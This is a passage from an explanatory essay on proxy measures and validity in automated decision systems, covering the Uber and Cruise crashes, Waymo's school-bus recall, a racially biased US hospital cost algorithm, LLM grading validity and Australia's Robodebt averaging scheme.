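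The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give priority to one system if both sent commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, is better evidence. The test used the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

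### The operator

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

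The operator could have provided an independent check, because she could recognise a person with a bicycle without the system's labels. Uber relied on this check but did little to maintain it. Supervisors rarely looked at video from the operator-facing cameras. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and research on automation shows that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as the failures become rarer.

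People at Uber also knew about jaywalkers. Operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed away from crosswalks. They told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers on public roads, "routinely" according to one part of its report and "occasionally" according to another. The software's designers could have learned about these pedestrians by asking the operators.

### What 50,000 trips can show

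Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times. Its records from September 2016 until the accident list no collision in which a test car in autonomous mode hit a pedestrian. The rule of three roughly measures how reassuring such a record is. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the event has probability p on each trip, the probability of n trips without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

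n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher probability would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The earlier figure for 1,000 harmless radar tracks and a false-match rate of 0.3% comes from the same calculation.

For 50,000 trips the bound is 3/50,000 = 0.00006, or one collision in about 17,000 trips, which is about 190,000 miles. In 2018 American drivers killed roughly one pedestrian for every 500 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car kills pedestrians no more often than that, a company would need to drive it about 1.5 billion miles without such a death, or more than 130 million trips around this loop.

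The rule also assumes that the trips are alike, but Uber kept changing its software. And the record covers the car and its operator together, so a trip still counted as collision-free if the operator braked for someone who walked into the road. Counting how often operators had to intervene for pedestrians would have been much more informative about the software.

Trips are also a poor unit for measuring a danger that arises on only a few of them. Suppose that 1 trip in 100 (an invented figure) met someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Then 50,000 trips would include 500 such encounters, and a record with no collisions would give an upper bound on the collision rate of 3/500, or 0.6% per encounter. A system that hit 1 in 200 of these pedestrians could have produced that record.

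### Types that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to an event that somebody has already named. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way of estimating the probability of meeting something new, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N observations include n₁ types that occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen type is

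P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with people and objects in the road, and staff sort them into 140 types, 25 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 25/10,000 = 0.25%, or one in 400. If a car has 20 encounters on each trip, the fleet can expect a new type about every 20 trips.

This works because an encounter picked at random from the 10,000 is of a type missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 25 whose type occurred once. The probability of that is 25 in 10,000. The next encounter on the road should have about the same probability of being a new type, as long as conditions do not change. The estimate gives the combined probability of all the unseen types, but it does not identify them or show whether they are dangerous.

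It also depends on someone recognising an event as new. If the staff had put those 25 unusual encounters under "other", that label would have had 25 examples, no type would have occurred only once, and the estimate would have fallen to zero although nothing on the road had changed. The woman in Tempe would not have raised the estimate if the staff had used the system's labels, because they would have recorded her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", all of which the fleet must have encountered many times.

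Very fine distinctions cause the opposite problem. If staff record the colour of every pedestrian's coat, nearly every encounter becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100%. It seems best to separate two situations when the car ought to respond differently to them, but somebody who understands driving has to decide when it should.

As an independent check, people could watch the cars' video without seeing the system's labels, describe what is in the road, and then compare their descriptions with the labels. Uber regularly reviewed parts of its video during development. One easy way to choose parts is to look for objects whose labels keep changing, as the woman's did, because this suggests that none of the categories fits them well. Reviewers should also watch some parts chosen at random, since the system may give an object the wrong label and never change it.

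### Organised searches for unknown hazards

Two standards published after the Tempe crash give developers a more systematic way of looking for such problems. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", concerns dangers that can arise when nothing has broken. It calls their causes functional insufficiencies, and divides driving situations into four groups:

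| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system handles them safely | Engineers change the design or restrict where the car may drive |
| **Unknown** | They do no harm | Engineers try to discover them |

Engineers first analyse the known situations and test how the system handles them. They then search for unknown hazardous ones, for example by driving for long periods, varying the conditions in simulations and studying accidents. The search can stop when they have good reason to think that the remaining risk is acceptable, by criteria that the developer has to set and justify.

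Whether a situation counts as known depends on whose knowledge is considered. Uber's operators knew that people cross away from crosswalks, but the software's list of goals did not include doing so. Uber could have moved this situation into the top row without any more driving.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard includes long lists of hazards and other matters the argument must consider, which give designers categories from outside their own company. It also asks developers to monitor measurements that would reveal a false claim once the car is in use. For example, a developer that claimed its system recognised pedestrians wherever they crossed could monitor how often pedestrians' labels changed. But the lists come from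 what people already know, so they are more useful for noticing neglected dangers than for discovering ones nobody has thought of.

Researchers have also tried to estimate how complete a catalogue of driving situations is. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards. The number of packets depends mainly on the rarest card. If a type of situation occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet needs about 30,000 hours for a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

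In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2019), De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues divide driving data into activities and estimate how the measurements of each activity are distributed. They judge the data to be more complete as these estimates become more certain. They tested the method on artificial data with known distributions and on a small amount of real data. Both methods can help a developer decide whether to collect more data, but analysts still have to choose the types or activities. If they file a person pushing a bicycle under "cyclist", a catalogue can appear complete without a category for people pushing bicycles.

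### A person under the car: San Francisco 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres.

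Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, reconstructs the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complains that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check every detail.

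One fault was that the system misclassified the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the other road users involved and the location and apparent severity of the impact. The front bumper hit the woman, but the system recorded a side impact, partly because the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar at that distance. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the system failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

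The other likely fault was that the system had no category for somebody under the car. None of the characteristics that Cruise lists records this. Cruise gives the list only as examples, so the missing category is an inference, but the car's behaviour supports it. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected them after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. According to Koopman, the car stopped early because a wheel was slipping against her legs, and it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

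These faults need different repairs. If the system had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have stayed where it was, even without detecting anyone underneath. But if a cyclist rode into the side of a car and fell under it, the system would correctly record a side impact, and the car could still drag the cyclist while pulling over. Cruise told regulators that its software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Its recall report does not state whether the updated system checks for people under the car.

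Driving more miles would have been a slow way to find this problem. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one such collision. An analyst using a method such as STPA could have found the problem sooner by asking when "pull over" is a dangerous command.

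The Cruise system also lacked a category it needed earlier. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, the system's predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the system did not account for that possibility. Cruise describes its car's impact with her as unavoidable. According to Koopman, Exponent found that braking 0.78 seconds before that impact, when the woman entered the car's lane, would have avoided contact completely. Some Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an accident. But Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

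Near misses can provide evidence long before injuries do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an inquiry with its *ODI Resume* (2025), which counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians but only five collisions. Cruise had stopped operating by then, so no further experience on the road will show how well its remedy works.

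### When a school bus is no longer stopping traffic

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm extended. In December 2025 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had driven past such buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its arm.

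Waymo's system evidently had a category for these buses, and the cars at first responded correctly. The fault was in judging when the situation had ended. The cars would have passed a test that checked only whether they stopped for a bus. The test also needs to continue until the bus has retracted its arm, while children cross and other vehicles move.

School districts found many of the violations, documenting 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. At least some of Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm. These pictures are a good record because they do not depend on Waymo's labels.

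Waymo's driving experience is much less useful here. Government Technology reports that its system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. But according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 onward, so none of those miles were driven with it. The new software also arrived around the start of the school year, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the release introduced the fault or the cars were just encountering more school buses.

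Encounters with stopped buses are a better unit than miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 such encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 results in a violation. Each encounter should last until the bus turns off its signals, and the software should stay the same throughout.

Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said it now believed its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district still recorded five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates.

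The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a human check on the system's category, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

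Five human drivers passed the same bus, which gives Waymo's comparison some support. One bus cannot establish a rate for either group, but camera footage from many buses could, if someone counted how many vehicles in each group met a stopped bus and how many passed it illegally.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. School districts may have been watching more closely by then, so the increase does not prove that the cars had become worse. But the remedy clearly did not eliminate the problem. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That is somewhat encouraging, although the period includes the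 summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

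## Health need measured by cost: a US hospital algorithm

No instrument can measure how much a patient needs extra care, so hospitals that rank patients by need have to use a proxy. In the United States, many have used predicted medical spending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

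### Two assumptions behind the score

The algorithm helped to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so a hospital wants to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Working that out directly would mean estimating how each patient would fare with the programme and without it. Hospitals and developers instead made two domain assumptions:

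- The patients who need the most care will benefit most from the programme.
- The patients who will cost the most need the most care.

Healthcare Finance News identified the algorithm's maker as Optum. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The claims list the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

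### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients who received primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. They had no contact with the maker until they finished the analysis.

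The researchers compared Black and white patients with equal scores by counting the chronic conditions active in the year the score covered. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers also used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, they calculated that the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar implied differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%. The medical standard for a dangerous blood sugar level does not depend on spending, so these tests were an independent check on the score.

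To see how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until the next white and Black patients they compared were equally ill. These replacements raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure measures the gap well but poorly predicts what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know a year ahead. As the researchers describe it, the procedure also only replaced white patients with Black patients, so a very ill white patient below the threshold never got a place.

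Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients. A hospital that looked only at percentages could easily have missed the problem, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so they might have seemed over-represented.

### Accurate about cost for both groups

The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Among the 5% with the highest scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score therefore meant nearly the same cost for both groups, a property that statisticians call calibration. If E stands for an average, C for cost, H for illness and R for the score, the results were

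E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

Tests of the algorithm against its own target could show only how well it predicted costs. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The society did not make the algorithm, but it judged it against the target in the algorithm's specification, so its evaluation could not reveal that cost was a poor measure of need.

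The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble arranging transport, time off work and child care, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

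An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly can still select the wrong people. Suppose that groups A and B have the same needs, but the health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on group A and $800 on group B. If the programme admits anyone who will cost at least $8,000, people in group A qualify with 8 units of need, while people in group B must have 10.

| Units of need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets in |
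|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $7,000 | $5,600 | Neither |
| 8 | $8,000 | $6,400 | Group A only |
| 9 | $9,000 | $7,200 | Group A only |
| 10 | $10,000 | $8,000 | Both |

The programme admits members of group A who have at least 8 units of need, but members of group B must have at least 10. If each group has 100 people at each level of need from 1 to 12, the programme admits 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. If 8 units is enough to deserve a place, the 200 people in group B with 8 or 9 units are missed matches, even though the algorithm predicted everyone's cost to the dollar.

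Adding data that improves the cost predictions can make the selection worse. Suppose the algorithm has data on each patient's need but not the patient's group, and the groups are the same size. It will predict the average cost, $900 per unit of need, and admit everyone with 9 units or more, whichever group they belong to. If the developers then add each patient's neighbourhood, and neighbourhood reveals the group, the cost predictions become perfect and the thresholds go back to 8 and 10 units. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines the hospital algorithm to study which inputs to use when the target is a flawed proxy.

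### Seven kinds of evidence about a measure

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) bring together ideas that psychologists, educational researchers and political scientists have long used to judge measures. They use "construct" to mean something that people cannot observe directly and have to infer, such as need, social status or a teacher's effectiveness. Construct validity is a matter of degree, and they describe seven kinds of evidence for it.

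They treat reliability, whether a measure gives similar results when repeated, separately. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests the measure was unreliable. But a reliable measure can still be wrong. A hospital could add up a patient's bills repeatedly and get the same total each time, but that total would not reflect illnesses that nobody treated.

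**Face validity** means that the results look plausible. Cost looks plausible as a measure of health need because sicker people usually cost more to treat. Jacobs and Wallach regard this evidence as subjective and weak, but a measure that looks absurd is unlikely to pass the other tests.

**Content validity** means that a measure covers the whole concept and nothing else, and combines the parts sensibly. The people choosing the measure first have to decide which meaning of the concept they intend. As a measure of health need, cost leaves out untreated illness and includes access to care. Adding up dollars is also a doubtful way to combine the parts, because a $30,000 operation that cures someone counts for as much as $30,000 of repeated emergency visits.

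**Convergent validity** means that a measure agrees with other validated measures. Cost passes a rough version of this test because it rises with the number of chronic conditions, but the two measures disagree about Black and white patients with equal scores. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures with the same fault gives false reassurance. For example, ten algorithms that predict cost may agree closely and all be wrong about need.

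**Discriminant validity** means that a measure does not capture something it isn't meant to. The $1,801 cost difference between equally ill patients is evidence that cost partly measures access to care. Jacobs and Wallach note that only 18% of the patients the algorithm selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. This is weaker evidence, because 18% was more than the Black share of the sample.

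**Predictive validity** means that a measure predicts relevant facts that did not go into it. The usual test in machine learning instead checks whether an algorithm predicts its target for patients who were not in its training data, so an algorithm can pass by correctly predicting next year's bills. To test predictive validity, Obermeyer and colleagues looked at patients' blood pressure and blood sugar, and found that patients with the same score were not equally healthy.

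**Hypothesis validity** means that the measure supports what people already have good reason to believe about the concept. If cost measures need, it should show greater need among Black patients. It does, but only weakly. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Someone who checked only the direction of the difference would have concluded that cost passed this test.

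**Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people use the measure. Here, sick Black patients lost places to healthier white ones. A bad consequence is a good reason to look at the other evidence again, but it does not always mean that the measure is inaccurate, because people can also use an accurate measure badly.

Several of these tests would have found little if the researchers had pooled all the patients, because cost and illness rise together across the population. The fault appeared when they compared the two groups at the same score. They could make that comparison only because someone suspected that race might matter and the hospital had recorded it, even though the algorithm didn't use it.

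### Training on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different target: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the algorithms on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. For each algorithm, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile and calculated what share of all costs and conditions those patients accounted for.

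| Training target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on the target it was trained to predict, so developers cannot choose a target by comparing each algorithm's accuracy on its own target. They have to decide which column matters. The choice of target had a modest effect on the first three columns but nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients.

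If a hospital mainly wants to prevent emergencies, avoidable cost seems a better target than total cost. The patients selected by the algorithm trained to predict avoidable cost accounted for more of the avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and more of them were Black. This algorithm was somewhat less accurate at predicting total cost, but that matters less for preventing emergencies.

The maker repeated the main analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new target included health and the test counted illnesses, and the result does not show that patients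 became healthier. The repeat analysis also shows that the maker already had the data it needed to find the fault.

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores, because they could examine patients and judge their needs without looking at cost. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, though by their own statistical test chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors may not be solely to blame.

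### Better proxies are still proxies

A count of chronic conditions measures health need more closely than a total of bills does, but it ignores severity. An underactive thyroid and heart failure each count as one condition, although heart failure usually needs far more care. Avoidable cost does distinguish between mild and severe illness, but patients who cannot get to a hospital do not incur any.

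Medical records also depend on who receives care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes and no blood test on record to reveal it. If this happens more often to Black patients, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the real difference. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* similarly warns that diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources, and that even physical measurements can mislead. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups.

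The inputs can have the same fault as the target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives the example of a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict strokes. These do not cause strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, whose strokes are more likely to be recorded.

A hospital could reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of its registered patients for an examination, whether or not they had recently seen a doctor. The examiners would find some of the illnesses missing from the records. The examinations would cost money. The people least able to attend a normal appointment might also miss this one, so the hospital would need to visit some of them at home.

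Even perfect medical data would not settle what "need" means. Suppose the programme has one place and three candidates. The first will cost the most, the second is the most seriously ill, and the third is less ill but would improve the most with a nurse's help. An insurer might choose the first, and a doctor might choose the second or third. Jacobs and Wallach consider the meaning of need in these programmes clear enough, because hospitals state that the sickest patients will benefit most. But the hospitals may be wrong about who benefits most, and choosing between the second and third candidates is partly a moral question.

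Obermeyer and colleagues think it was reasonable for the algorithm's maker to predict cost, since one aim of the programme is to save money. If that were the only aim, cost would be a much better target, although the hospital would still need to know which costs the programme can prevent. The hospital should write down what it wants before it tests a proxy. Otherwise people can advertise the algorithm as a measure of need, then defend it as a measure of cost when someone criticises it.

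### Whether some targets are beyond repair

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases in the target are fixable. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are much less hopeful. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight important systems, including Optum's, and looked for seven recurring faults in each.

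One of those faults is a mismatch between the target and the construct. Wang and colleagues argue that this mismatch can never disappear completely, because people can rarely observe what they care about. Social scientists have the same difficulty, but they usually study averages, whereas these systems decide what happens to particular people. Redesigning the algorithm may reduce the error, but the developer still cannot honestly describe accuracy in predicting the target as accuracy in predicting the construct.

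The crime example is more troubling than the hospital one. American courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the widely used COMPAS algorithm defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police sometimes arrest innocent people, fail to catch many guilty ones and watch some groups more closely than others. A developer could use crime reports instead of arrests, but these omit unreported crimes. The hospital could compare cost with blood tests, while a court has no comparable record of undetected crime. People can measure and reduce a proxy's error only if they have independent evidence about the thing it stands for.

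A second fault would remain even if the hospital could measure need perfectly. The person at greatest risk may not be the one the programme can help, so a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision. Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors, two of whom later studied the hospital algorithm, argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because carrying one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case so simple. Care management is not that simple either, because it is meant to change what happens to the patient.

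Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers. Their draft called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", but the version published in 2024 says instead that they "fail on [their] own terms". Shifting the burden seems right for the hospital algorithm. The maker was able to run the decisive comparison on millions of patients once somebody asked, and it would have been far better to run it before hospitals used the scores.

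The case for rejecting the whole class of systems is weaker, because an unavoidable error may still be small and the alternatives also rely on proxies. Johnson and Zhang, whom Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that officials who write ordinary eligibility rules often have vague aims, pick attributes by intuition and never test the result. A rule that defines poverty by an income threshold has to pass the same tests of validity as an algorithm. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns these tests into questions that an organisation can discuss before it builds a particular tool. This seems the better approach, provided the organisation is willing to abandon the tool if the answers are bad.

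Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone above a minimum standard has an equal chance of a place. In care management, a lottery would also let the hospital test whether the neediest patients benefit most, which it cannot do just by measuring need better. If 1,000 patients met the standard for 500 places, the hospital could compare those who got places with those who didn't a year later and see whom the programme had helped. The hospital would still have to set the minimum standard, and it might reasonably refuse to leave the very sickest patients to chance.

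### How researchers now check proxies

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method meant to detect a bad target before anyone trains a full algorithm on it. AEquity compares how easily a program can learn a target for different groups of patients. Its developers tested it on the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They report that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, was enough to find the least biased target.

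A check that needs so few patients could be useful to a small hospital. However, the developers already knew from Obermeyer and colleagues that total cost was the worst of the three targets, so a harder test would use targets whose faults nobody has yet studied. The method can also only choose among the targets people give it, so if every candidate depends on access to care, the best may still be poor.

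Other researchers consider the effects of the decision as well as the target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), whose authors include all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, argues that prediction systems of this kind are policy interventions. On that view, a hospital should judge its algorithm as it would judge a new clinic, by what happens to patients after it starts using the scores.

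The same questions arise when developers test language models. Many developers ask one model to grade another's answers, because paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. The grade is a proxy for the quality of the answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to this practice. It separates random errors, which make a grade change when someone repeats the test, from systematic errors, which push grades in the same direction every time. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces random errors but not systematic ones, just as adding up the hospital bills again would not have revealed untreated illness.

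To test whether a grading model rewards length instead of quality, a developer can take 200 answers, add a paragraph of harmless repetition to each, and have the model grade both versions. If the longer versions score higher, the grade lacks discriminant validity. The developer can also compare the model's grades with those of human experts, as long as the experts agree reasonably well with one another. But if the experts also prefer long answers, their grades will match the model's and the comparison will miss the fault. To find it, the developer could give the answers to people who need them for a task and see whether the answers with higher grades help them do it better.

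## Annual income averaged into fortnights: Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency was not free to choose its own definition of "income". Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they actually earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the agency nevertheless claimed debts from people by dividing their annual earnings evenly into fortnights, a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

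### From a tax record to a debt

People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight to the Department of Human Services (DHS). Their employers separately reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how DHS combined the two:

1. DHS took the person's pay for the tax year from the tax office's records.
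2. It divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the result with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that the report had been correct.
5. If the person did not do so, it demanded repayment of the benefit that someone with the higher income would not have received.

If x₁ to x₂₆ are a person's earnings in each fortnight and A is the annual total, the tax record establishes only that

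x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₆ = A

The scheme's domain assumption was that each of the 26 fortnightly amounts equals A/26, which is true only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income each time. Her annual pay is A$26,000, so the system assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, and she appears to have underreported her income by A$13,000. The debt would be smaller, because a benefit falls by only part of what a person earns. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones).

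| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,850. The average is too low while she works and too high while she doesn't, but the errors do not cancel because she received no benefit while she was working. The division is correct, and the program would pass any test against its specification. But in the specification, "income in this fortnight" means one twenty-sixth of a year's pay, which is not its meaning in the statute.

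The same rule can miss real overpayments. If a man on benefits all year earns A$2,600 in a single fortnight and reports nothing, he has been overpaid A$600. Averaging assigns him an income of A$100 a fortnight, too little to reduce his benefit, so the system finds no debt.

The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that DHS often averaged income over the employment period the employer had given rather than the whole year, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If the woman's employer had given the exact dates of her job, the system would have assigned her A$2,000 in each working fortnight and nothing afterwards, and she would have owed nothing. But the dates could be wrong, and even correct dates would not help a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week.

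### Why the government wanted the scheme

The government said it introduced the scheme to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. It included the scheme in a 2015–16 budget package called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

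Some people had been overpaid. The 2026 court settlement includes a class of people whose debts DHS recalculated from better evidence and who owed at least as much as it had collected. Comparing tax records with fortnightly reports was also a sensible way to find cases worth investigating. DHS already did this for about 20,000 files a year. Its staff contacted the people involved, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. They sometimes used averages, but often the person had agreed that the result was accurate.

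The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and its savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Under the scheme, a mismatch was enough to establish a debt, when previously it had been a reason to investigate.

In 2018 officials defended averaging to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. They said averaging relied on the best available evidence and was used only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide their own. This is a weak defence, because DHS could have asked the employers. A lawyer quoted by LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, also points out that officials had to be satisfied that someone was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot establish.

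### What became of the checks

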